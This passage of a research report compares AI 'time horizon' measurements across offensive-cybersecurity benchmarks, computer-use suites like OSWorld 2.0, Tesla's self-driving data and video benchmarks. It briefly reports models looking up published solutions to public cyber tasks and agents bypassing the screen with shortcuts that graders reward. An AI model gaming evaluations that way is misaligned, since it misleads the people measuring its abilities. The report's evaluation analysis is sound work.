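| Limit per task | 15 or 25 tool calls on the longer sets | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
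| Horizon | 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025 | 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5; no reliable upper limit for the newest models |
| Doubling time | About 5 months since 2019 | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 months since 2024 | 8 months, later revised to 4.7 months since late 2024 |

The horizons in the table are not directly comparable. AISI's figure for Sonnet 4.5 is an 80% horizon. The corresponding 50% horizon would be between 1 and 1.5 hours if cyber tasks had the same slope as METR's software tasks, but the slope could well be different.

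Peters' shortest tasks, some only a second long, require a single command or part of one. The longest come from capture-the-flag competitions, where contestants search a purpose-built system for a hidden piece of text, the flag. Submitting the flag solves the task, so scoring is as simple as in a mathematics contest. Of the 552 tasks, 462 belong to sets in which no task takes longer than ten minutes, so the strongest models' horizons depend on relatively few tasks. Each model attempted each task once, and Peters thinks chance probably explains why o4-mini, a small model, narrowly beat the larger o3.

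Peters compared the six-minute horizon with about an hour for software, but METR's original figure for o3 was 110 minutes, nearly twenty times as long. Some of the gap may be real. Peters suggests that one wrong step can make an attack fail with little indication of what went wrong, whereas a programmer can usually run the code and fix it.

The human times are probably another large part of the explanation. For CyBench, the set with the longest tasks, Peters used the time until the first team in the original competition solved each task. The fastest of many expert teams needs much less time than an ordinary professional working alone, and team members can divide the work. Peters also used these tasks as reference points when estimating times for the other competition sets, so the bias affects those estimates too. In a comment on his post, Peters agreed that this could account for a significant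 part of the difference from METR. The same bias affects Project Euler, whose human times also come from the fastest solvers.

Other weaknesses bias the results in the opposite direction. The tasks were public, and Peters considers it nearly certain that many of them were in the models' training data. He also found models searching the web for published solutions until he restricted their access.

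Models had improved by late 2025. According to Peters, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of its selection of CyBench tasks on the first attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 80% of CVE-Bench, which tests models on real vulnerabilities in web applications. Peters and his colleague Jack Payne planned a larger study with repeated attempts, time estimates from a professional, and two more benchmarks with real vulnerabilities, CVE-Bench and CyberGym. The Lyptus study appears to be the result, since it uses Peters' five sets and these two benchmarks.

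Lyptus found horizons of just over three hours for the best models of early 2026. Most of the apparent jump between the two studies, from six minutes to three hours in about eight months, seems to come from better estimates of how long humans take, different tasks and more generous limits. Growth that fast would mean the horizon doubled about every seven weeks, whereas Lyptus's own trend since 2024 implies a horizon closer to an hour for the best models of mid-2025.

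Their long-run growth rates also differ. Starting from GPT-2 in 2019, Peters finds a doubling time of five months and Lyptus one of 9.8 months. Much of the difference probably comes from the estimates for the oldest models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* puts the start of the Lyptus trend at about 30 seconds. Extrapolating back from Peters' six minutes at one doubling every five months gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.03 seconds, far shorter than any of the tasks. Rates from recent models are more reliable, and Lyptus's doubling time for those, 5.7 months, is close to Peters' figure. Even so, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 both lie above the Lyptus trend lines.

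Lyptus also estimated how quickly this capability reaches models whose weights anyone can download. GLM-5, the strongest recent one it tested, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models, or about one doubling of the time horizon.

### How the token budget changes a horizon

A token budget limits how much text a model can process in one attempt, and the attempt counts as a failure if the model runs out before finishing. Longer tasks usually need more tokens, so a tight budget lowers success rates most on long tasks and shortens the horizon.

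Lyptus tested GPT-5.3 Codex with different token budgets. Its horizon was 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and, The Decoder reports, 10.5 hours with ten million. Increasing the budget fivefold made the horizon 3.4 times as long, an increase that the Lyptus trend since 2024 would produce in about ten months.

Some of this increase may come from retrying tasks rather than from the larger budget. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned online summary of the study, Lyptus gave the larger budget only to attempts that had failed. Even without more tokens, a model with a 50% chance of solving a task has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in two independent tries. First attempts that succeeded partly by luck would have stayed in the results. Isolating the effect of the budget would require repeating every attempt with ten million tokens.

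Token budgets nevertheless matter a great deal in AISI's tests. AISI limits its tests to 2.5 million tokens and uses only simple agent software, which it acknowledges makes models look weaker than they are. The fixed limit keeps results from different years comparable. Without it, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate horizons.

A constant token limit can still distort the trend. AISI found in separate, larger tests that recent models benefit more than older ones from additional tokens. If that is also true here, the same limit holds back newer models more than older ones, and the measured doubling time is too long. Lyptus also took its result with ten million tokens as a sign that it was underestimating the rate of progress.

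METR's original software study instead gave models enough computation for their performance to level off. Its horizons therefore describe what a model can do when cost is a minor concern, rather than within a set budget as in the cybersecurity studies. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours on METR's software tasks and 3.2 hours on Lyptus's tasks, and different budgets may explain part of the gap. Peters' limit of 15 or 25 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) was probably even tighter for long tasks. MathArena allowed up to 200 calls on Project Euler.

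### AISI's trend and the end of its scale

In AISI's tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. In November 2025 the institute estimated that time horizons on these tasks doubled every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time at 80% success to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn, so it does not depend on one exceptional model.

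Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. It is hard to establish how far they exceeded the trends because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more and none above 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. The human times are also least reliable for these tasks, because AISI has timed experts on only a few of them. AISI leaves open whether the two models are a single jump or the start of faster growth.

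Like METR's suite, AISI's no longer has long tasks that the best models reliably fail. Length may still predict difficulty for tasks longer than 12 hours, unlike on GPQA Diamond, where it stopped predicting difficulty among questions of similar size. Adding longer tasks to AISI's suite would make a horizon measurable again.

AISI has two longer exercises, which it calls cyber ranges. Each simulates an attack on a small company network, and the model begins with access to it. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the other, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. These tests allowed up to 100 million tokens, forty times the limit for the shorter tasks, and AISI expects performance to improve further with more. It does not calculate horizons from the ranges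 because two exercises are too few. The simulated networks have no active defenders, but AISI plans to add them in future versions.

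## Computer use and driving

Computer use is an AI agent's ability to operate websites and programs built for people with a screen, keyboard and mouse. Much office work is done in such programs. In its July 2025 study, METR found far shorter time horizons for computer use than for software, mathematics or science questions. The study also includes an estimate for Tesla's self-driving system, which improved much more slowly than AI did in the other domains.

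### Tasks on desktops and websites

OSWorld gives an agent a virtual computer running Ubuntu Linux, with programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice suite and the image editor GIMP. Typical tasks are to delete a shop's cookies from the browser, centre the title of a document or save a video's subtitles as a file. The agent receives a screenshot, a text description of the elements on the screen, or both, and responds with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. A script for each task then checks the result, such as the saved file. Xie and colleagues included 101 tasks that involve several programs and 30 impossible tasks, which the agent should report as impossible. They allowed an agent at most 15 steps per task.

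OSWorld's human times come from computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or used the programs before. Their median time was just under two minutes, though a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. They completed 85% of the tasks that take less than a minute and 81% of those that take one to three minutes, but only half of those that take longer. An office worker who uses LibreOffice every day would presumably be faster. The students' times are therefore probably long compared with those of METR's experienced baseliners, which makes OSWorld's horizons look longer than they should.

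WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, its administration pages, a discussion forum and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. According to *WebArena* (2023), GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks and people completed 78.24%. Xie and colleagues timed people on 100 of these tasks and found that they took a median of 35 seconds and succeeded on 88%. *WebATLAS* (2025) attributes the human failures to impossible tasks. If people can complete 88%, such tasks make up at most about an eighth of the benchmark. Each one counts as a failure for the agent and so shortens its horizon a little.

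Human time on this kind of task also includes a lot of waiting. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers five operating systems, reports that tasks took people an average of 46 actions and 207 seconds on Android phones, but 89 actions and only 165 seconds on macOS. Slow menus and loading screens add to the human time without making a task harder for an agent, so human time should predict difficulty less well here than in programming.

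### The gap in 2025

METR gives different figures for the gap in different parts of its study. In the summary, horizons for OSWorld and WebArena are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. In the main findings, they are about 50 times shorter as of March 2025, and in the conclusion, OSWorld horizons are about 100 times shorter than those for coding or mathematics. METR does not reconcile these figures. They may partly reflect different comparisons, since the software and reasoning horizons themselves ranged from about 50 to 200 minutes. If the software horizon is 100 minutes, a factor of 40 to 100 means that agents could do computer tasks of 1 to 2.5 minutes.

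Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the best system on OSWorld completed 42.5% of the tasks, which gives a similar result. The median task takes 155 seconds with METR's correction for human failure. Because the score is slightly below 50%, the horizon is slightly shorter than that, at just under two minutes. The assumed slope of 0.6 hardly affects this estimate because the score is so close to 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a software horizon of 110 minutes at the time, about 60 times the OSWorld horizon.

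Horizons for computer use grew at a similar rate to those for software and reasoning but were about two years behind. METR regards this trend as very uncertain because it had to assume the slope.

The original OSWorld results allow a rough check on that assumption. One of Xie and colleagues' agents, based on OpenAI's GPT-4V, completed 17% of the tasks under one minute, 13% of those between one and three minutes, and 5% of those over three minutes. If typical tasks in the first and last groups take 30 seconds and five minutes, the slope is about 0.4. That is flatter than METR assumed but well above 0.25, the value below which METR considers a horizon meaningless. This estimate comes from a single weak agent, but it suggests that longer OSWorld tasks are harder.

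### Did agents fail because they missed the buttons?

METR suggested that poor tools for operating the screen might explain the gap. It cited Xie and colleagues' review of 550 failed attempts by GPT-4V agents, more than 75% of which contained inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent often wrote the right plan in its notes but then clicked beside the button. It might click the same wrong place again, or open an unrelated program and be unable to get back.

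METR writes that these failures were "due to" inaccurate clicks, but Xie and colleagues report only that the failed attempts contained them. An agent that misses a button may also have chosen the wrong menu. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that clicking was only part of the problem. GPT-4V's success rate rose from 5.26% with plain screenshots to 11.77% with screenshots that had a numbered box around each element, which let the agent name a number instead of working out coordinates. If missed clicks had been the only obstacle in three quarters of its failures, removing them would have raised the rate to about 76%.

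WebArena is harder still to reconcile with this explanation, as METR acknowledges. Agents on WebArena can read the structure of a web page as text, so they can select a link by name and don't need to aim at it. Yet their horizons were about as short as on OSWorld. A table in *WebOperator* (2025) lists later agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o with success rates between 15% and 53%. Even 53% implies a horizon of less than a minute if the median task takes people 35 seconds. (METR took its WebArena times from published recordings, which may give a somewhat different figure.)

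Xie and colleagues also found problems that more accurate clicking would not solve. One agent, asked to reduce the brightness of an image in GIMP, did not know which menu to use and tried them at random until it ran out of steps. Changes to the screen easily confused agents. On 28 tasks where they had succeeded about half the time, their success rate fell by 60 to 80% when the researchers moved or shrank the window or opened irrelevant programs.

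### Near the top of OSWorld

According to the news site gentic.news, the developers of OSWorld released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025 after fixing more than 300 faults in its tasks. Agents have since come close to the maximum score on this version. Epoch AI had expected scores above 85% by the end of 2025, but agents seem to have taken about half a year longer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% by June 2026, and *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports scores above 85% in July. In August, the top system scored 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a category that excludes agents with a text description of the screen or a separate channel for running code.

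These scores exceed the human success rate of 72%, but they do not show that agents are better than an experienced user. The human rate was measured on students who were new to the programs, before the tasks were repaired. People who failed because a task was faulty might pass it now.

The scores are also too high to give a precise horizon. If every task took the median time of 155 seconds, a score of 86% would mean a horizon of about 20 minutes with a slope of 0.6, an hour with a slope of 0.4 (as in the early GPT-4V results), and seven minutes with a slope of 1.2. A more precise estimate would require computer tasks that take people much longer.

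### OSWorld 2.0 and its two scores

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes such tasks. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times the median for the original OSWorld. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim in an old-fashioned web portal. It must learn the rules from a tutorial, match receipts in an email account with charges in a bank account, and find personal details in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should do. It also has to ask the user about an inconsistency in the records before it can submit the claim.

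A script checks the final state of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints. The partial-credit score is the average share of checkpoints that an agent satisfies, weighted by importance. The full-completion score counts only tasks on which the agent satisfies every checkpoint. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would get 95% partial credit but complete only a quarter of the tasks. Estimating a time horizon requires the probability of completing a task, so only the full-completion score can be used. Epoch AI also uses full completion in its chart of the benchmark.

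The two lower-scoring models in the table come from XLANG Lab's tests, and the others from a leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* page.

| Model | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% |

The scores that companies announce can easily mislead. OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, the Astra figure is partial credit on a subset of the tasks. The Sol figure supports this, since it is close to that model's partial credit in the table and more than twice its rate of full completion. Steel.dev also lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 77.9% partial credit and 41.7% full completion. Those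 numbers come from Anthropic, which had modified the tasks and the grading, so they can't safely be compared directly with the table.

### The horizon in 2026, by inference

XLANG Lab did not calculate a time horizon from these results, and there appears to be no published update of METR's 2025 estimate, so the current gap can only be inferred from the scores.

METR noted in 2025 that two benchmarks in the same domain would give a rough estimate of the slope of the curve relating success rate to task length. Computer use now has two benchmarks with very different task lengths. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of OSWorld-Verified, where the median task takes 155 seconds, and 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes 96 minutes. A logistic curve through these two points has a slope of 0.57, close to the 0.6 that METR assumed. It reaches 50% at about 19 minutes, a time horizon roughly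 ten times the best one of spring 2025.

The results by task length point to a similar range. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks estimated at under 45 minutes, 19% of those between 45 and 90 minutes, 17% of those between 90 and 137 minutes, 5% of those between 137 and 163 minutes, and none of the longer ones. Fitting METR's curve to these five groups, using a typical time for each, gives a slope of about 0.6 and a horizon of roughly nine minutes. The nine-minute figure is an extrapolation, because none of the four models with published results by length completed half the tasks even in the shortest group.

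METR estimated a software horizon of 12 hours for the older Claude Opus 4.6, nearly 40 times Opus 4.8's 19 minutes for computer use. Opus 4.8 presumably has a longer software horizon than Opus 4.6, so its gap is probably larger, which would put it within the range that METR found in 2025. Claude Opus 5 has a much longer computer-use horizon of about an hour, implied by its 44.3% success rate, which is close enough to 50% that the slope matters little. How far this narrows the gap is unclear, because METR's software suite can't reliably measure models this strong.

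All these figures depend on human completion times, which vary in quality. For OSWorld 2.0, two annotators independently gave a range for each task, such as 10 to 30 minutes or two to five hours, and XLANG Lab averaged the midpoints. These estimates are for a skilled user, whereas the original OSWorld times come from students new to the software. METR warned that benchmarks in the same domain can differ in more than task length. OSWorld 2.0 tasks have more requirements to satisfy, and ten of the 108 change while the agent is working, so part of the drop from 83.5% to 20.6% may not be due to task length.

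XLANG Lab concludes that time-horizon trends from software "transfer only partially" to computer use. Tasks that take people longer were generally harder for agents, but agents also did badly on tasks that people find easy. Only 11% of the tasks that take people under half an hour were easy for agents, defined as an average of more than 70% partial credit across five models. This is weaker evidence against the time horizon than it seems, because models with horizons of around ten minutes should fail many tasks of 20 or 30 minutes, and some of the five models were much weaker than GPT-5.5.

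XLANG Lab's individual cases are more convincing. In a travel-booking task, the user has to close an advertisement that drifts across the screen. A person does this at once, but an agent chooses where to click from a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time it clicks. The agent misses even though it located the button correctly in the screenshot. This difficulty has little to do with how long the task takes a person.

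### What goes wrong in longer computer tasks

Most failures on OSWorld 2.0 have other causes. Agents forget requirements, overlook messages that arrive during the work, guess when they should ask the user, and submit results without checking them. They spend less than 7% of their effort noticing and repairing their own mistakes. In the expense task, Claude Opus 4.7 kept much of the evidence through a long series of steps but had lost some exact amounts and attachments by the time it submitted the claim.

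XLANG Lab's labels for each attempt, which GPT-5.5 assigned and people checked, provide a second test of the mouse-click explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reading the screen or selecting elements on it in 46% of its attempts, compared with 20% for GPT-5.5. Yet Opus 4.7 completed 14% of tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13%, which suggests that such trouble was not the main obstacle. In about 85% of its attempts, each model produced a plausible result that was wrong in some required detail.

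GPT-5.5 has less trouble with the screen partly because it often avoids using it. It devotes 78% of its effort to code, files and programming interfaces. Agents already avoided the screen on the original OSWorld. One that was asked to cut a section from a video with GIMP used a command-line program instead. Such shortcuts can earn full marks because the scoring scripts check mostly the final state. Some of the rise in computer-use scores may therefore come from better programming, and that part would not carry over to an application that an agent can use only through the screen.

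More steps do not necessarily help. GPT-5.5 scored about 14% with a limit of 150 steps and did no better with 300 or 500. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a larger token budget was associated with a much longer horizon. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8's extra effort does raise full completion, but it costs about $72 per task, compared with about $25 for GPT-5.5.

### Turning Tesla's disengagements into a horizon

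Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. A disengagement occurs when the driver takes over or the system hands back control. METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success on a one-hour task. The data come from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two independent tracking apps. They are the only data in the study from real-world use rather than a benchmark.

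METR first converted distance into time by assuming that half the distance was driven in cities at 30 miles per hour and half on highways at 60. A mean distance of 100 miles between disengagements therefore becomes a mean time of 150 minutes, with 100 minutes in the city and 50 on the highway.

The next step assumes that a disengagement is equally likely in every minute of driving. If the mean time between disengagements is k minutes, the probability of driving t minutes without one is

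P = e^(−t/k)

Setting P to one half gives t = k ln 2, or about 0.69k. A system that averages 100 minutes between disengagements therefore has a 50% horizon of 69 minutes. The horizon is shorter than the mean because a few very long drives raise the mean. Holmes and Schmitt fitted the same exponential curve to Project Euler, and the curve has no separate slope to estimate.

The 80% horizon in this example is 22 minutes. Epoch AI gives autonomous vehicles as the classic case of a task that needs far more than 80% reliability. The same system could drive for only one minute with a 99% chance of avoiding a disengagement.

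METR found that the time horizon of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. This is equivalent to the number of disengagements per hour falling by about a third each year.

An hour of driving also differs from an hour of debugging because most of a long drive repeats the same short tasks, such as keeping in lane and giving way at junctions, and driving one stretch of road rarely depends on what happened on the last. A long drive is more like METR's thousand separate mathematics problems than one connected software project. It becomes harder with length mainly because every minute is another chance to fail. The FSD horizon is therefore best understood as a measure of reliability, and comparing its length with a software horizon is not very informative.

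### Weaknesses of the driving data

The drivers in the data are volunteers who decide when to turn the system on. METR points out that they may use it only in conditions they know it can handle, which would make the measured horizon too long. This could also distort the trend, with the data understating the improvement if drivers trust newer versions on harder roads, or overstating it if they learn over time which junctions to avoid. Drivers also differ in how readily they take over, and a cautious driver may do so when the car would have managed. METR left out software versions with few city or highway miles, but this does not correct for the choice of routes.

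Differences between roads also undermine the assumption of a constant failure rate. Suppose the system averages 20 minutes before a disengagement on half of all drives and 180 minutes on the other half. The overall mean is 100 minutes, so the formula gives a horizon of 69 minutes. But half of the drives would end within about 35 minutes, because the difficult ones fail so early. Real roads vary at least this much, and an average distance alone is not enough to calculate the size of the error.

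METR considers the omission of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, a bigger problem, since Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. METR traced the best available systems in the other domains, so a trend for Tesla alone may not represent progress in self-driving. Waymo does not publish the figures METR would need. It has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell how to interpret that claim, and companies can define an intervention in very different ways. At METR's assumed city speed, even 1,000 miles between comparable failures would mean a horizon of about 23 hours. The choice of company could therefore affect the estimate more than several years of progress at Tesla's rate. METR's estimate also ends in mid-2025, so the 20-month doubling time describes earlier versions of FSD.

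### A simulated robot arm

RLBench tests whether a system can move objects with a simulated robot arm. METR used the lengths of the demonstrations as human task times, but how long a movement takes may have little to do with how hard it is to work out. METR drew no separate conclusion from this benchmark.

General-purpose models have since entered this field. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) cites an early evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra outperformed specially trained systems on many robotics benchmarks without task-specific training. Different evaluations gave Astra different amounts of information about the tasks and allowed it different numbers of actions, so their results are hard to compare. Converting such scores into a time horizon would also require human task times.

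## Video understanding and freelance prices, where length does not predict difficulty

Unless longer tasks are also harder for AI, there is no clear length at which its success drops to 50%. In its July 2025 study, METR found two obvious stand-ins for task length that poorly predict whether a model will succeed: the length of a video it must answer questions about, and the price of a freelance programming job.

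### How a weak slope makes a horizon unstable

Rearranging METR's curve gives the horizon h implied by a success rate p on tasks of a single length t:

h = t × 2^(ln(p/(1 − p))/β)

When p is 50%, the horizon equals t. If p rises to 60%, the logarithm is 0.405 and the horizon grows by 0.405/β doublings.

| Slope (β) | Doublings gained when success rises from 50% to 60% | Horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
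| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 8.1 | about 280 |

On a 100-question benchmark, the score of a model with a true success rate of 50% will vary by chance, falling between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Across that range of scores, its estimated horizon would be 0.6 to 1.6 times the true value if the slope is 0.6, but 1/17 to 17 times the true value if the slope is 0.1.

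Growth rates become just as arbitrary. Suppose the best score on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 60% in a year. The doubling time is 18 months with a slope of 0.6 and six months with a slope of 0.2, even though the models have improved by the same amount. METR excludes the worst of these cases from its trends by requiring a slope of at least 0.25.

### Scores on short and long videos

In a typical video benchmark, a model answers multiple-choice questions about a video. Video-MME has 900 videos, from 11 seconds to an hour long, and 2,700 questions with four options each. *Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under 2 minutes, 74.3% on videos of 4 to 15 minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The long videos are on average 30 times as long as the short ones, or about five doublings. After a correction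 for guessing, the log-odds of success fall by only about 0.18 per doubling.

METR extrapolates that Gemini's score would drop below 50% only on videos of more than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. That figure appears not to correct for guessing. With the correction, the same two scores for short and long videos give a horizon of about two hours. Subtitles raise Gemini's score to 84.5% on short videos and 77.4% on long ones, which flattens the slope to 0.10 and lengthens the corrected horizon to more than eight days. These gains of 3 to 10 percentage points are too small to show that the model can handle videos a hundred times as long.

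Other benchmarks show a similarly weak relation between length and difficulty. LongVideoBench's videos last from 8 seconds to an hour. According to METR, GPT-4o's score drops by only 10% from the shortest group to the longest, and models usually do worse on videos of 8 to 15 seconds than on those of 15 to 60 seconds. In *Visual Context Window Extension* (2024), the open model LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B follows this pattern, scoring 57.6% in the shortest group, 61.6% in the next, and 45.9% on videos of 15 minutes to an hour.

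LVBench has 103 videos averaging 68 minutes, and METR found that video length barely affected success on it. *ALLVB* (2025), a paper on another benchmark of hour-long videos, reports that GPT-4o was about as accurate on videos of 130–140 minutes as on those of 105–115 minutes. This is only weak evidence that length doesn't matter, because the lengths differ by less than a third of a doubling. Even with a slope of 0.6, GPT-4o's accuracy would have dropped by only a few percentage points.

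Part of the drop has causes other than length. Fu and colleagues point out that their long videos have more reasoning questions, which are harder at any length. Many models also receive a fixed number of frames (still images taken at regular intervals), so they get fewer frames per minute from a longer video.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o on *CG-Bench*, a benchmark with videos of 10 to 80 minutes, and gave it 128 frames per video. It scored 55.6% on videos of 10 to 20 minutes and 49.4% on those over an hour. That is one frame every 7 seconds in a 15-minute video and one every 33 seconds in a 70-minute video. The footage needed for an answer lasts 19 seconds on average, so in a long video it can fall entirely between two frames. People who saw only 128 frames scored 60%, compared with 90% for people who watched the whole video.

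### Measuring only the relevant footage

Most of a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so total length could be a poor measure of difficulty even if the length of the relevant part is a good one. CG-Bench can be used to test this because its annotators marked the segments that contain each answer.

METR ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,000 CG-Bench questions and compared its success rate with the length of the footage relevant to each question. The success rate fell by 0.0087, just under one percentage point, with each doubling of that length. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.0206 to 0.0032, so the data are consistent with either a very weak decline or none. A slope of 0.6 would have meant a drop of about 12 points per doubling, but even the steepest decline in the interval corresponds to a slope of only about 0.1.

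METR does not specify whether the model received whole videos or only the relevant clips. The model's overall score of 48.7% suggests clips, since Chen and colleagues report 48.3% for GPT-4o-mini on clips and 33.4% on whole videos. If METR did use clips, its result shows that longer relevant passages are hardly more difficult to understand, but not how much harder they are to find in longer videos. The 15-point difference between clips and whole videos suggests that finding the relevant passage is a real obstacle, although the sparser sampling of frames from whole videos probably accounts for some of the difference.

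LVBench would allow a similar test with other models, because its annotators also marked the shortest segment needed for each answer. *WorldMM* (2025) already sorts its questions into those that need less than 30 seconds of footage, 30 seconds to five minutes, or more than five minutes.

### Video length is not human answering time

Estimating a time horizon requires comparing success with the time a person needs, and none of these results does that. METR used video length as the human task time for Video-MME but warned that people with an interactive player can probably answer much faster. Someone asked for the final score of a football match, for example, can skip to the end.

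A person can also need much longer than the video lasts. In *VideoReasonBench* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a typical video shows a sliding-number puzzle whose tiles are visible only at the start or the end. The viewer has to follow every move to work out the arrangement at the other end. People took an average of 223 seconds per question, on videos that last an average of 54 seconds, and got only 73.8% right. Video length can therefore be far too high or far too low as an estimate of human time.

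METR thought that human answering times might predict difficulty better but found no ready source of them. There still appears to be no benchmark of long videos with a human answering time for each question. The newer ones mostly report how accurate people are:

- *EgoMonth* (2026) has 1,443 questions about month-long videos filmed from the wearer's point of view. Three annotators with unlimited time scored an average of 94.2%.
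- *Video-MME-v2* (2026) gives human accuracy as 94.9%, on 800 videos that last about ten minutes on average.
- *PlaylistEval* (2026) covers video that lasts a day or more and does report human times, with medians of 7 to 11 minutes, apparently for each pair of answers that people compared. An AI model had already found the key moments for them, so these times leave out most of the search.

Timing people on LVBench would be a more direct test. If models failed more often on the questions that took people longer, it might still be possible to measure a time horizon for video.

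### Why a longer video may not add steps

Longer software tasks may be harder because they have more steps that can go wrong, but METR suspects that the number of basic steps in a video question does not grow with the length of the video. One Video-MME question, for example, requires the model to connect a man's injury three and a half minutes into a video with his reappearance 24 minutes later. If the video had an extra hour of unrelated scenes, the model would still only need to connect those two moments.

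An experiment by Liu and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Flash provides some support for the view that video length does not predict difficulty. On Video-MME, the model scored 71.5% with the full video, 64.1% with a random half of it removed, and 45.6% with no video at all. Guessing would give 25%, so the model could answer many questions from the wording and general knowledge alone, and the length of the video can hardly matter for those. On VideoReasonBench, where each answer depends on a chain of moves, removing half the video reduced the score from 27.4% to 12.2%.

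Scores on VideoReasonBench also fall as the number of moves grows. Seed1.5-VL, a model from ByteDance, scored 15.1% on videos with 5 to 9 moves and 7.8% on those with 10 to 14. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, dropped only from 58.2% to 53.9%. If the chance of error per move were constant, its score would have fallen to about 40%, so that assumption overstates the effect of extra moves on this model.

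Very brief events can also make a task difficult. *VideoACE* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the relevant footage lasts a median of 0.9 seconds. In one example, a model must count the kicks that land on a pad in under a second. Five models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, got this wrong when they processed the video once, but all five got it right when they could inspect it in several steps.

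### Freelance jobs and their prices

SWE-Lancer, a 2025 benchmark by Miserendino and colleagues, uses real freelance software jobs. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it contains more than 1,400 tasks from the marketplace Upwork that paid over $1 million in total. In some tasks, a model writes the software itself, from small bug fixes to features worth up to $32,000. Tests then run the finished program as a user would, and experienced engineers have checked these tests three times. In the other tasks, the model acts as a manager and picks the best of several technical proposals, and the scoring compares its pick with the original hiring manager's.

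METR found that the success of OpenAI's o1 on freelance jobs did not vary significantly with their price range, even though clients should pay more for jobs that take longer. This surprised METR because the skills seem close to those in its own software tasks and in SWE-bench Verified. If price did predict success, it could replace time in a "task value horizon", the price at which a model succeeds half the time.

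METR does not explain this result. Prices may also reflect the client's urgency and budget and the number of available freelancers, so two jobs of equal length could have very different prices. The result covers only one model, and the lack of a significant relation does not prove that there is none. It also does not show whether human time predicts difficulty on these jobs, because testing that would require timing engineers on them.

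### Measures that serve better

Where length does not predict difficulty, METR recommends reporting the percentage of tasks a model completes. On Video-MME, a percentage shows progress without extrapolating to videos many hours long. It still has the weaknesses that led METR to propose the horizon, but a horizon with a slope near zero does not fix them.

For SWE-Lancer, METR suggests either an unweighted average or the "earn rate", the share of the available money that a model would have earned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 26.2% of the programming tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks, which would have earned it about $403,000. The earn rate counts one $32,000 job as much as 128 jobs worth $250 each, which is appropriate for estimating the market value of the work a model can do. The unweighted average is safer for judging the model's ability, because a few expensive jobs cannot dominate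 it.

Stricter scoring can also make a percentage more informative. Video-MME-v2 has four related questions for each video. In groups that test a single skill, the score is the square of the share of correct answers, so three correct answers out of four earn 56% instead of 75%. In groups that follow a chain of reasoning, correct answers after the first mistake earn no credit. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answers 66.1% of the individual questions correctly but scores 49.4 under these rules, while people's results fall from 94.9% to 90.7. The second rule also makes credit for each step depend on getting the earlier steps right, which a longer video does not do by itself.

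CG-Bench has a stricter test, in which a model must choose the right answer and also locate the footage that supports it. GPT-4o's score drops from 45.2% to 4.4% on this test, but people's scores also drop, from 90.3% to 29.8%, so much of the decline must come from disagreement about where the relevant footage begins and ends.

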